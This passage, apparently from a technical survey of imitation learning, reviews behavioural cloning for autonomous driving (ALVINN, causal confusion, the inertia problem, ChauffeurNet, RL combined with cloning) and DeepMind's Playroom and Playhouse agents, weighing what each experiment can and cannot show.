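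A formula thus supplied the correct actions that DAgger gets from an expert. This took no human time, but it worked only for errors that Pomerleau had anticipated. The shifted images fit none of the four kinds of added information in the earlier table, since neither the demonstrator nor the agent produced the situations they show. Pomerleau reports no run without them, so their exact contribution is unknown.

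Shifting an image changes the van's apparent position on the road, but it cannot add a passing car. A four-minute training drive contains few passing cars, and the network could steer erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, added modelled images of such rare events. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

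In another failure, a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right swerved from side to side when it drove the road in the other direction. Pomerleau found that it had been steering mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

### When more input makes driving worse

A cue is more misleading when the driver's own action produces it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and the light stays off because the network doesn't brake. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to rely on the view of the pedestrian, and it drives well.

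Any input that reveals the previous action can have the same effect as the light, including the car's speed and its recent positions. Drivers hold a pedal down for seconds at a time, so the last action predicts the next one very well. But in a rollout, the last action may have been the policy's own mistake, whereas in the recordings a person had a reason for it.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out loss and the score.

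They also cite Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the car covered only about half the distance, and the average number of interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9. Collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although the spread in those counts is nearly as large as the counts.

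Their remedy starts by training one network on random subsets of its input features, so that it contains a policy for every subset. A search then looks for the subset that the expert relies on. The search either queries the expert on situations where these policies disagree most, or runs the policies and compares their rewards. This took far fewer expert labels than DAgger, but it still required some interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids interaction by assuming from the start that the previous action is the misleading cue. It calls the failure caused by relying on this cue the copycat problem.

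### The car that never starts again

The problem is easy to work through for a car at a red light. Suppose that a recording has ten frames per second and that a stop lasts 20 seconds. The driver keeps still in 199 of the 200 frames and presses the throttle in the last. Now take a policy that ignores the traffic light and gives "stay" a probability of 99.5% whenever the speed is zero. Its average log loss over these frames is

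$$\frac{199\times(-\ln 0.995)+(-\ln 0.005)}{200}\approx 0.03$$

A policy that responds to the traffic light could bring the loss on stops close to zero. But if stops make up a tenth of the data, that would lower the average loss across the dataset by only 0.003, so training does little to make the network use the light.

In a rollout, the policy stops correctly at a red light. Its speed is now zero, which makes "stay" the most likely action, and staying keeps the speed at zero. If the policy always takes the most likely action, the car remains stopped after the light turns green. If it samples its actions instead, the car sets off after 20 seconds on average, whatever the colour of the light. The same kind of loop kept Cowling's robot arm from ever leaving its rest position.

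Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program that knew the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. The cloned policy received a single camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn right". They counted a rollout as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. Most of their best overall results came from only 10 hours of data, which they attribute to the extra hours mostly repeating the same few behaviours.

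To counter the problem, they added a second head that predicts the car's speed from the image features alone. The recordings already include the speed, so this is an auxiliary loss of kind (a), an extra objective on the same demonstrations. To predict speed from an image, the features have to encode cues such as free road ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The action head can then base acceleration on these cues, even though it still receives the measured speed as an input.

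The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts, in which the car reached its goal in time and without a collision.

| Traffic | Training conditions, no speed head | Training conditions, speed head | New town and weather, no speed head | New town and weather, speed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The two policies differ only in the speed head, so the comparison is cleaner than most in this field. But retraining the same network with another random seed can also change the result substantially. From twelve training runs, Codevilla and colleagues estimated this variation at 4% in an empty town and 38% in dense traffic. The 24-point gain in the empty new town is therefore the hardest to attribute to chance, and the gains in dense traffic are much less certain.

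These figures are also success rates, not counts of stuck cars, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from cars that now restart. Codevilla and colleagues still saw some cars fail to restart, and say that the speed head is not a final solution.

### Which driving failures more data can cure

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert, so no cause was hidden. Cloning would learn to ignore the brake light if it had unlimited recordings that covered every situation. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to limited data, or to a network that cannot represent the expert. They agree that a hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data, as in the example of the prize and the frog.

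They therefore distinguish three regimes, each with its own remedy. If the policy class contains the expert, collecting more data is enough. If it doesn't, and the expert never enters some situations, then in the worst case the only thing that helps is having the expert label the learner's own rollouts. In the intermediate case, which they call the Goldilocks regime, the policy class doesn't contain the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally.

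Let $C$ be the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the policy reaches a situation to how often the demonstrator does. If the car is half a metre off centre in 1% of the demonstrator's frames and 10% of the policy's, $C$ is at least 10. Cloning's extra cost in this regime is at most $TCu\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the task length, $u$ is the cost of one mistake and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can remove the factor $C$ without further expert labels. Running the policy in the simulator shows which situations it reaches, and training then gives more weight to recorded examples of those situations.

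Failing to restart after a stop looks like a problem of the middle regime, where relevant examples are rare but exist. Every recorded stop at a light ends with a frame in which the speed is zero, the light is green and the driver accelerates, and training could give these frames more weight. Careful drivers provide no examples of a car sliding towards a ditch, so that is a different kind of problem.

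The argument also fits Codevilla and colleagues' finding that more data made inertia worse. Their demonstrator had information that a camera could not show, so the policy could not fully match its behaviour, and the extra hours of data added little variety. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* also treats the range of situations in the demonstrations as the basic limit on cloning.

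### ChauffeurNet: synthetic mistakes and penalties

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, extended ALVINN's idea to city traffic. At Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, they had about 26 million recorded examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. Their network took in a map-like drawing of the scene from above, with the route, the traffic lights and other road users as boxes, and predicted the car's path over the next two seconds. When trained only to copy the recorded driving, the network still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

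To discourage the network from copying its last action, ChauffeurNet hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Otherwise, the paper explains, a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down.

Drawings are easier to alter than photographs, so Bansal and colleagues could create driving mistakes in realistic traffic. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the displaced point and the original end, so that the car returned to its original path after the mistake. Some of these curves ran off the road or through other cars, and they deliberately kept them.

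They also added five losses. The collision loss penalises overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users:

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, $B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers pixel $(x,y)$ at future step $k$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The road loss applies the same penalty to everything outside the road, and the geometry loss applies it to everything outside a car-wide band along the target path. These three losses act directly on the driving output. The other two train extra heads, which predict where other road users will go and which parts of the drawing are road.

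The synthetic paths and the penalties depend on each other. No recorded driver crashed, so once the network's predictions are close to the recorded paths, the collision loss has almost nothing to penalise. The synthetic paths supply collisions, but the cloning loss conflicts with the collision loss on these examples because it trains the network to follow a path even if it leads through a parked car. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried switching off the cloning losses on a random half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout.

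They tested five versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and simple lane following, so the table covers two harder tests.

| Version | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| M0: cloning, past positions hidden in half the examples | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never |
| M1: M0 plus synthetic paths | Hits it about half the time | About half |
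| M2: M1 plus the five losses | Hits it about half the time | About half |
| M3: M2 with half the weight on cloning | Hits it about half the time | Always |
| M4: M2 with imitation dropout | Hits it in 10% of cases | Always |

Half of the recoveries came from the synthetic paths alone. Adding the losses made no clear difference in either test while cloning kept its full weight. The remaining recoveries appeared only once cloning had less influence, and the model passed parked cars safely only with imitation dropout. In a third test, approaching a slow car, M3 did better than M4, which twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass.

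The losses seem to matter when combined with synthetic data and weaker imitation, but no version had the losses without the synthetic paths, so their separate effect is unknown. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the three penalties from that of the two prediction heads, because M2 introduced all five at once. Each test had 20 variations, so a single variation changes the result by five percentage points.

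Held-out error was a misleading measure of driving ability here too. M0 predicted the expert's path more accurately than M4 on ordinary recorded driving, but M4 drove far better. Bansal and colleagues later drove a real car with M4, but judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Adding reward to imitation

ChauffeurNet's penalties apply to predicted positions in a fixed set of examples, so the network never has to deal with the consequences of its own driving during training. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a later study from Waymo, let the policy drive in simulation and combined reinforcement learning with cloning. The policy maximises

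$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward $R$ over the policy's own rollouts, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The second is the cloning objective on the demonstrations $D$, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward is negative when the car is within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road and zero otherwise, so the policy has to learn everything else about good driving by imitation.

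The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. A separate network ranked the segments by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments collided or left the road. Route progress is the distance the policy covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

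| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Route progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Imitation in the policy's own rollouts, no reward | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

Lu and colleagues highlight a 38% reduction in failures on the hardest segments. This matches the comparison with the method in the second row, a relative of GAIL that already practises in simulation. Compared with cloning, the combined policy reduces failures by 55%. The second-row method achieves about half of that reduction, which suggests that practice in the policy's own rollouts helps even without a reward. However, the comparison with cloning is not perfectly matched, because the cloned policy chose among 217 fixed actions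 and the combined one had continuous controls.

Imitation in the policy's own rollouts had the lowest failure rate across all segments. The combined policy also covered about 10% less of the route than cloning. Dividing failures by distance reduces the combined policy's advantage over cloning across all segments from 23% to about 14%. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without major harm to safety.

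The other road users in this simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car after the car had left the recorded path. For the second method, 6 of 40 failures were collisions of this kind. Some of these collisions might not have happened with drivers who could brake.

Cloning also failed less often in the hardest cases when it was trained on difficult recordings. The failure rate was 9.74% after training on 6.4 million ordinary segments and 5.79% after training on 400,000 difficult ones.

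### Cloned driving and traffic simulation in 2025 and 2026

Even in today's driving networks, which are far larger than those in these studies, a car's current motion can still substitute for an understanding of the scene. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a strong camera-based planner's view of the scene with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The planner then had the road layout and the car's speed and acceleration, but no information about current traffic. It scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

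In most of the examined cases where this planner stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began. Continuing to brake was enough, because the first version of NAVSIM takes a single four-second path from the planner and never returns the consequences to it. The planner also drove more cautiously, so it avoided collisions but made somewhat less progress. Scores fell much further on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with longer routes and new sensor input after every planning step.

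*Diffusion-2BC* tests whether an auxiliary loss can still help a modern policy, using an extra head that predicts the expert's command directly. In its first driving test, which marked the route on the input, policies with and without the extra head both learned to drive for the full 3,000 steps without an infraction, but the extra head cut the training needed from 300 passes through the data to 150. These results come from three training runs of each policy, with each run tested on ten new routes.

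The differences were much larger without a marked route. The best average distance, in the simulator's units, was 305 with the extra head and 52 without it. A policy trained only to predict the command directly reached 125 and repeated the same path every time. In a town not used in training, the figures were 384, 166 and 71.

The result is promising for a loss that needs no new data, but the evidence is weak. Each method was trained only twice, every rollout in a test began at the same place, and the reported averages come from the best of many saved versions of each network. A simple control program provided the demonstrations, there was no moving traffic, and running a red light did not end a rollout. The test therefore provides little evidence about the copying and collision problems in the earlier studies.

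To address those problems, current work tends to train the policy on its own rollouts. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) regards reinforcement learning as a complement to imitation, useful for interacting with other traffic and for recovering from the policy's own errors. Rollouts are also used in traffic simulation, where networks control all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a test vehicle. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe there as cloning followed by fine-tuning on rollouts. Some developers reward realistic rollouts, while others select those that stay close to the recordings and train on them as new demonstrations.

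Hwang and colleagues warn that this second stage can make simulated driving less varied. Their initial objective, like the score in Liu and colleagues' analysis, penalises unlikely behaviour but not the omission of behaviour that real drivers show. At a junction where most drivers go straight on, every simulated car may therefore do so. To prevent this, the researchers add a term that favours variety. Their simulator ranks first for realism on Waymo's public benchmark, and adjusting the new term restored most of the original cloned model's variety while keeping the gains in realism.

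## DeepMind's Playroom agents of 2020: cloning with and without auxiliary losses

A driving policy has the same task on every trip, so researchers can base an extra loss on what they know about driving, but an agent that takes typed requests gets a new task with each one. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained agents of this kind in 2020, first with cloning alone, then with two auxiliary losses added, and then with practice in the environment as well. People rated each version, so we can work out how much each addition helped.

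### The room and the players

The Playroom is a simulated L-shaped room whose longest walls measure 6 to 10 metres. Each episode starts with a new arrangement of furniture, shelves, doors and windows, plus 4 to 12 toys and household objects in ten colours and three sizes. Each player controls a robot that can move, look around, and pick up or drop objects. The agent has the same controls as a person. It receives a 96-by-72-pixel colour image of the robot's view and any text the other player has typed.

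Two people played at a time, a setter and a solver. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with an extra request such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter looked around the room, made up a suitable instruction or question, and typed it. The solver had to carry out the instruction or answer the question. The setter ended the episode once the solver had succeeded or clearly failed, and no episode lasted longer than two minutes. The players were paid contractors who sat apart and swapped roles every half hour.

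The group recorded 610,608 of these episodes and kept 61,140 of them out of training. Episodes lasted 55 seconds on average, for a total of about 9,300 hours of play. Setters typed 320,144 different messages, so a typical instruction occurs only once or twice in the data.

No program can check whether a solver has obeyed an instruction that someone has just invented, so the group had no ordinary reward to train on. People could have rated the agent's attempts, but *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* points out that an agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand ratings for each positive one. The group therefore started with imitation and left training on human ratings for later.

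Cloning had trouble with these recordings because the informative moments are rare. At most moments, the players press nothing. The group cut every idle stretch down to two steps, which should weaken the tendency to stand still that stopped Cowling's robot arm. Players typed at only about one moment in 2,000, so the group spread each message over several moments, one word at a time, which raised the share to about 6 in 2,000. Cloning alone still produced very poor language, however long the training ran. The group never established why, but suspected that the frequent movement signals drowned out the rare language signals. The auxiliary losses were meant to supply information about words and objects at every moment.

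### Language matching and object-in-view

The language-matching classifier, which has to tell whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode, trains on a batch of $B$ recorded episodes at a time. The software pairs each image with its own instruction, and then with the instruction from the next episode in the batch. The last episode takes its false instruction from the first. The loss is

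$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\ln D_\theta(v_{n,t},\,l_{n,t}) + \ln\big(1-D_\theta(v_{n,t},\,l_{n',t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $v_{n,t}$ is the image at moment $t$ of episode $n$, $l_{n,t}$ is the instruction in that episode, and $l_{n',t}$ is the instruction from the next episode. $D_\theta$ is the classifier's probability that an image and an instruction belong together. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 1.39 per moment. One that outputs 0.9 for true pairs and 0.1 for false pairs has a loss of 0.21.

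The classifier takes its input from the part of the agent's network that combines images and words, so a low loss requires features that connect the two. The group applied the loss only to recordings of solvers, who usually walk up to the relevant object and look straight at it. Setters often type about something on the far side of the room, and language matching did not teach the agent to recognise distant objects well enough.

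The object-in-view loss addresses distant and partly hidden objects. At each moment, the software picks a colour and an object, such as "yellow duck". Half of the time it picks a combination that is in the image, and half of the time one that is not. The simulator supplies the right answer. The network turns each of the two words into a list of numbers and averages the lists to get $w$. A small extra head turns the agent's memory of the episode into another list, $h$, of the same length. The predicted probability that the object is in view is

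$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h\cdot w}}$$

where $h\cdot w$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss is $-\ln p$ if the object is in view and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is not. If $h\cdot w$ is 2, for example, $p$ is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 when there really is a yellow duck in view and 2.13 when there isn't.

The group gave the language-matching loss a weight of 1, the same as the movement loss, and the object-in-view loss a weight of 20. The losses have different scales, so these weights don't show which one mattered more.

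### A reward for reaching the situations people reach

The group also let the agent practise, using a version of GAIL, an adversarial method that rewards an agent for behaviour that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from the expert's. Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), and the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how training alternates between the policy and the discriminator.

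In the original method, the discriminator receives both situations and actions. DeepMind's version received only what the solver observed, because the cloning loss already trained the actions. Write $d_{\pi^*}(s)$ for how often people reach situation $s$ and $d_\pi(s)$ for how often the agent does. The best possible discriminator and the resulting reward are then

$$D(s)=\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)+d_{\pi}(s)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s)=-\ln\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

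If people and the agent reach a situation equally often, $D$ is one half and the reward is 0.69. If people reach it ten times as often, the reward is 2.4, and if the agent reaches it ten times as often, the reward is 0.10. An agent that has wandered into a corner therefore gets more reward by returning to situations that are common in human play, an incentive that cloning does not provide.

In practice, the discriminator received about one second of images together with the text. Images contain so much detail that a network can separate people from agents by coincidences, such as the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one recording. To prevent this, the group randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and sheared the images. They also trained the discriminator on language matching, and gave the task of telling people from agents a weight of only 0.01. The reward therefore relied heavily on features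 learned from an auxiliary loss.

The discriminator did learn something about the task. In one episode, the solver had to put a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the group kept the same images but changed the robot in the instruction from white to red, the reward nearly disappeared.

During practice, one network played both setter and solver. As setter, it received a random prompt, explored the room and typed an instruction. A second copy, acting as solver, tried to carry it out. Only the solver's behaviour earned reward, but both roles kept training on the human recordings. The reinforcement learning discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 at each step. At 15 steps a second, a reward one second away counted for only about a fifth of an immediate one.

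Early in training, the setter often asked for impossible things, and the solver learned nothing from trying. To address this, the group used setter replay in half of the practice episodes. The simulator rebuilt the room from a recorded human episode and replayed the human setter's movements and words, so the solver practised on a sensible instruction in a room that suited the instruction. But a replayed setter can't respond to the solver, so this works poorly for tasks that involve a conversation.

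### How often the agents succeeded

Raters watched videos from the solver's point of view and marked each episode as a success or a failure. The group collected roughly 10,000 rated episodes for each agent. It took the instructions from held-out human episodes and replayed the setter's recorded actions. It left out two types of task that this setup could not test fairly, such as handing something to the setter.

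| Training method | Solver success (%) | Gain (points) | Share of total gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20.1 | – | – |
| Both auxiliary losses added | 37.3 | 17.2 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial training added | 46.8 | 9.5 | 25.8 |
| Setter replay added | 57.0 | 10.2 | 27.7 |
| People | above 90 | – | – |

The auxiliary losses brought the largest single gain, though the two kinds of practice together brought slightly more, 19.7 of the 36.9 points gained. The auxiliary losses closed about a quarter of the gap between the cloned agent and people, and the complete method closed about half. Agents that received no images or no text succeeded in fewer than 5% of episodes, so luck explains few of the other agents' successes.

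Videos with a replayed setter are not quite the same as interacting with a person, so the group also had people play the setter live, typing whatever instruction they liked in response to a prompt. Raters judged 27,895 of these episodes across the four agents. The best agent succeeded in 59.0% of its episodes, with 60.1% on instructions and 57.3% on questions. The agents ranked in the same order as in the video test, with similar success rates. The best agent did slightly better live than on video, perhaps because a live setter can step out of the solver's way.

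In a third test, the same agent played both roles, and raters counted an episode as a success only if the setter gave a valid instruction and the solver carried it out. The agent trained by cloning alone succeeded in 10.4% of episodes, and the agent with auxiliary losses succeeded in 23.6%. Adding adversarial training raised the rate to 33.9%, and adding setter replay raised it to 39.6%.

### Recognising objects and recovering from mistakes

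The group believes that auxiliary losses can't teach an agent to steer back to familiar situations. The success rates above can't test this claim, because an agent can fail either by misinterpreting what it sees in the room or by ending up in an unfamiliar situation. Other results in the study suggest that the cloned agent was very bad at interpreting what it saw.

The clearest evidence comes from the setter. When the cloned setter mentioned a coloured object, it named one that was really in the room 24% of the time. Auxiliary losses raised this to 66%, compared with 87% for people. Adversarial training and setter replay added only about three more percentage points, which makes sense because the setter earned no reward.

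To measure this, the group replayed held-out human episodes and recorded what the agent would have typed, so the agent's own movements had no effect on what it saw. The cloned agent still named the wrong things, so drift can't explain the failure. Its messages had about the same average length and variety of words as those of the agent with auxiliary losses, so it had learned to type like a setter but not to connect the words to the room.

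A simpler experiment gave a similar result for the solver. The group collected 40,498 successful human episodes in which each instruction was to put a particular object on the bed. A program scored the agents but provided no reward for training. The cloned agent learned to fetch objects and put them on the bed, but it apparently chose them at random.

Unlike the main comparison, this experiment also tested adversarial training without auxiliary losses. Adding either one to cloning clearly improved results, with auxiliary losses doing as well or slightly better, and adding both worked best. Adversarial training without cloning never improved on an untrained network, even with the auxiliary loss. Since each addition helps without the other, the shares in the table above probably depend on the order in which the group added them. If adversarial training had come first, it might have been credited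 with part of the 17.2 points.

The group also tested its agents on scripted tasks, in which a program issues a standard instruction or question and checks the result. The agents never trained on the scores. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Cloning without images | Cloning | With auxiliary losses | With adversarial training too | With setter replay too | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
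| Go to an object | 17 | 35 | 47 | 64 | 69 | 84 |
| Lift an object | 0 | 13 | 55 | 76 | 79 | 93 |
| Put one object near another | 2 | 14 | 19 | 32 | 37 | 65 |
| Name an object's colour | 14 | 18 | 43 | 47 | 57 | 73 |
| Say whether an object is in the room | 56 | 59 | 69 | 61 | 72 | 80 |
| Count objects | 28 | 27 | 34 | 32 | 28 | 85 |

The auxiliary losses helped most with lifting and naming colours, both of which depend on recognising an object. Practice, in the form of adversarial training and setter replay combined, added an average of 21 points on the three tasks that require movement, but only 4 points on the three questions. None of the methods taught the agent to count. The best agent scored no higher on counting than an agent that received no images and could only guess common answers.

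The lifting task ends in failure as soon as the agent picks up the wrong object, so an agent gets no credit for putting it down and trying again. The task of putting one object near another allows any number of attempts within two minutes. On this placement task, the auxiliary losses added 5 points and practice added 18, as we would expect if practice improves recovery and the losses mainly improve recognition. This is weak evidence, because the placement task also requires more steps than the others, and practice brought a large gain in lifting too, where agents get no credit for correcting a wrong choice.

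A direct test would put each agent in front of the wrong toy, or beside an object it had just dropped, and measure how often it still completed the task. The group reports no such test, so the results are consistent with the claimed limit on auxiliary losses but don't confirm it.

### Better agents that predict people less well

Throughout training, the group also measured how much probability each agent assigned to people's actions in held-out episodes. The agents with adversarial training assigned these actions less probability than the agents without it, but they did better on the scripted tasks, and human raters judged them successful more often. Choosing an agent by this measure would therefore have meant rejecting the ones that performed best.

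This is partly because the two groups of agents were trained on different objectives. Without adversarial training, the only objective for an agent's actions is to predict what people did, including their clumsy movements and lapses of attention. An agent that also earns reward will give up some accuracy in predicting people if this helps it reach situations that the discriminator rewards. The measure records the lost accuracy but not the benefit, because it covers only situations that people reached.

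Prediction accuracy also gives every moment the same weight. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind, 2022) explains that doing nothing for one step counts as much as grasping an object, even though a task may depend on a single grasp. In an invented example, a solver takes about 28 seconds to finish a task, or 420 actions at 15 per second, and the one decisive grasp counts for only 1/420 of the accuracy score.

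| | Loss on each of the 419 other actions | Probability of the grasp | Loss on the grasp | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.10 | 5% | 3.0 | 44.9 |
| Agent B | 0.12 | 50% | 0.7 | 51.0 |

Agent A predicts people's actions better overall, but agent B is ten times as likely to grasp the object at the right moment. Agent A scores higher because its tiny advantages on hundreds of unimportant actions add up to more than agent B's large advantage on the grasp, the one action that matters.

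Differences in how often the agents chose actions may also complicate the comparison. Agents with adversarial training chose 15 actions a second and repeated each one for two frames of the simulation. The group tried both 15 and 30 actions a second for agents without adversarial training, and found that 30 worked better. If the published comparison uses 30 for those agents, some of their advantage in prediction could arise because actions a thirtieth of a second apart are usually alike, and so easier to predict. Even so, the measure would still have ranked the agents wrongly.

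The group still used prediction accuracy to detect overfitting, which is when a network memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. They relied on the scripted tasks and human ratings to choose between agents.

### More recordings

The gap to human performance was still more than 30 points, and the group expected more data to close much of it. To test this, they trained two of the agents on random subsets of about 34,000, 68,000, 137,000, 274,000 and 548,000 recorded episodes. One agent used cloning and auxiliary losses, and the other added adversarial training.

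Average scores on the scripted tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the data, and the curves had not flattened at the largest size. This is encouraging, but the next doubling would take roughly 9,000 more hours of recorded play, and the one after that would take twice as many.

On the tasks that require movement, the agent with adversarial training gained more from each doubling of the recordings. Its advantage therefore grew over this range, whereas we would expect it to shrink if practice only made up for a shortage of recordings. The group did not run the same test for cloning without auxiliary losses, so we can't tell how many extra episodes would have matched the benefit of those losses.

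The variety of the recordings mattered as well as their number. The group removed the 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "place" or "position", then added an eighth of them back to the remaining data. On the task of putting one object near another, an agent trained on this mixture reached 60% of the score of an agent trained on all the data, compared with 7% for an agent trained on the same eighth alone. Skills such as finding and grasping objects evidently carried over from other tasks.

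Agents could also combine things they had learned separately. The group removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck and kept orange ducks out of the practice episodes, but left in other orange objects and ducks of other colours. When asked to lift an orange duck from among other ducks, the agent did almost as well as one that had trained with orange ducks. Auxiliary losses should encourage this kind of generalisation to unfamiliar images, but the group tested only an agent with both auxiliary losses and adversarial training, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible.

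### How well the experiment separates the causes

The increase from 20.1% to 37.3% is the study's main evidence for auxiliary losses, but the group added both losses at once. Although the appendix describes each loss in detail, it reports no agent trained with only one, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 17.2-point gain.

The object-in-view loss probably accounted for most of the setter's improvement, since language matching was never trained on setters' recordings and the group had found it insufficient for recognising distant objects. For the solver, either loss could have mattered most.

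The closest thing to a separate test of language matching involves a different network, which the group trained so that they could evaluate new agents without human raters. It judged from a video and an instruction whether a solver had succeeded. Adding a version of language matching improved its validation score by 3.38%. This shows that the loss can help a network connect words with images, but it is weak evidence of how much the loss helped the agents act.

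The judging network also had a distribution shift. It trained only on human episodes, where the recording stops soon after success, while the agents' episodes ran for a fixed time. Its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, fell from 82% on human episodes to 62% on the best agent's, compared with 50% for guessing. It still ranked the agents well because many of its mistakes cancelled out over thousands of episodes.

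The object-in-view loss used facts from the simulator that the recordings did not contain, so some of the 17.2 points may reflect extra information about objects rather than better use of the demonstrations. The successor agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) trained on the same recordings without those facts and beat the 2020 agent trained with both auxiliary losses by 20% on average on the scripted tasks. This makes it less likely that the simulator facts were essential, although the successor's network was also different.

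The results may also partly reflect chance. The group trained each type of agent only twice, with different random seeds, and used scores on the scripted tasks to pick the better run and the point at which to stop training. The margins of error on the human ratings, about one percentage point, account only for the limited number of rated episodes, not for how much the results would change if someone trained the agents again. Codevilla and colleagues found that this variation can be large for driving policies. The video and live tests of the Playroom agents agree closely, but both used the same trained networks, so their agreement doesn't rule out similar variation here.

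A 17-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only two runs, especially as lifting rose from 13% to 55%. The smaller gains from practice are less certain. Picking the better of two runs also favours methods whose results vary more between runs, as those of reinforcement learning often do.

Adversarial training changed several things at once. The agent practised in situations it had reached itself, earned a reward, and probably acted at a different rate. Each training step also used twice as much data, with 192 sequences from the agent's practice added to 192 from the human recordings. The discriminator had its own language-matching loss and used altered images. The 9.5 points reflect the combined effect of these changes, and the experiment can't show how much came from practice itself.

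Setter replay is the cleanest of the three comparisons because both agents had the same losses and the same amount of practice, and differed only in whether half of that practice used a recorded human setter. The extra 10.2 points suggest that what an agent is asked to do during practice matters a great deal, beyond the practice itself. The gain required no new demonstrations, only recordings the group already had.

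## DeepMind's Playhouse agents of 2021 and 2022: a simpler loss, then human feedback

The Playroom agents relied on several aids, including answers from the simulator, a discriminator and practice in the environment. In 2021, the same DeepMind group dropped all three and trained a better agent with cloning and a single auxiliary loss. A year later, it trained a slightly larger version of that agent further, using a reward learned from human judgements.

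### A bigger house and fewer losses

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* calls the 2021 agent the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA). It acts in the Playhouse, a set of connected rooms arranged at random, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. One person again set tasks for another, but episodes now lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each. The group recorded 2.94 years of play, nearly three times as much as in the Playroom, and setters typed 778,808 different instructions.

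The group trained the agent on the solvers' recordings with the cloning loss and one contrastive loss, which is almost the same as the language-matching loss of 2020 and slows training by less than 1%. It dropped the object-in-view loss, which needed answers from the simulator, as well as the discriminator and all practice. The only added information left was of kind (a), extra objectives on the same demonstrations.

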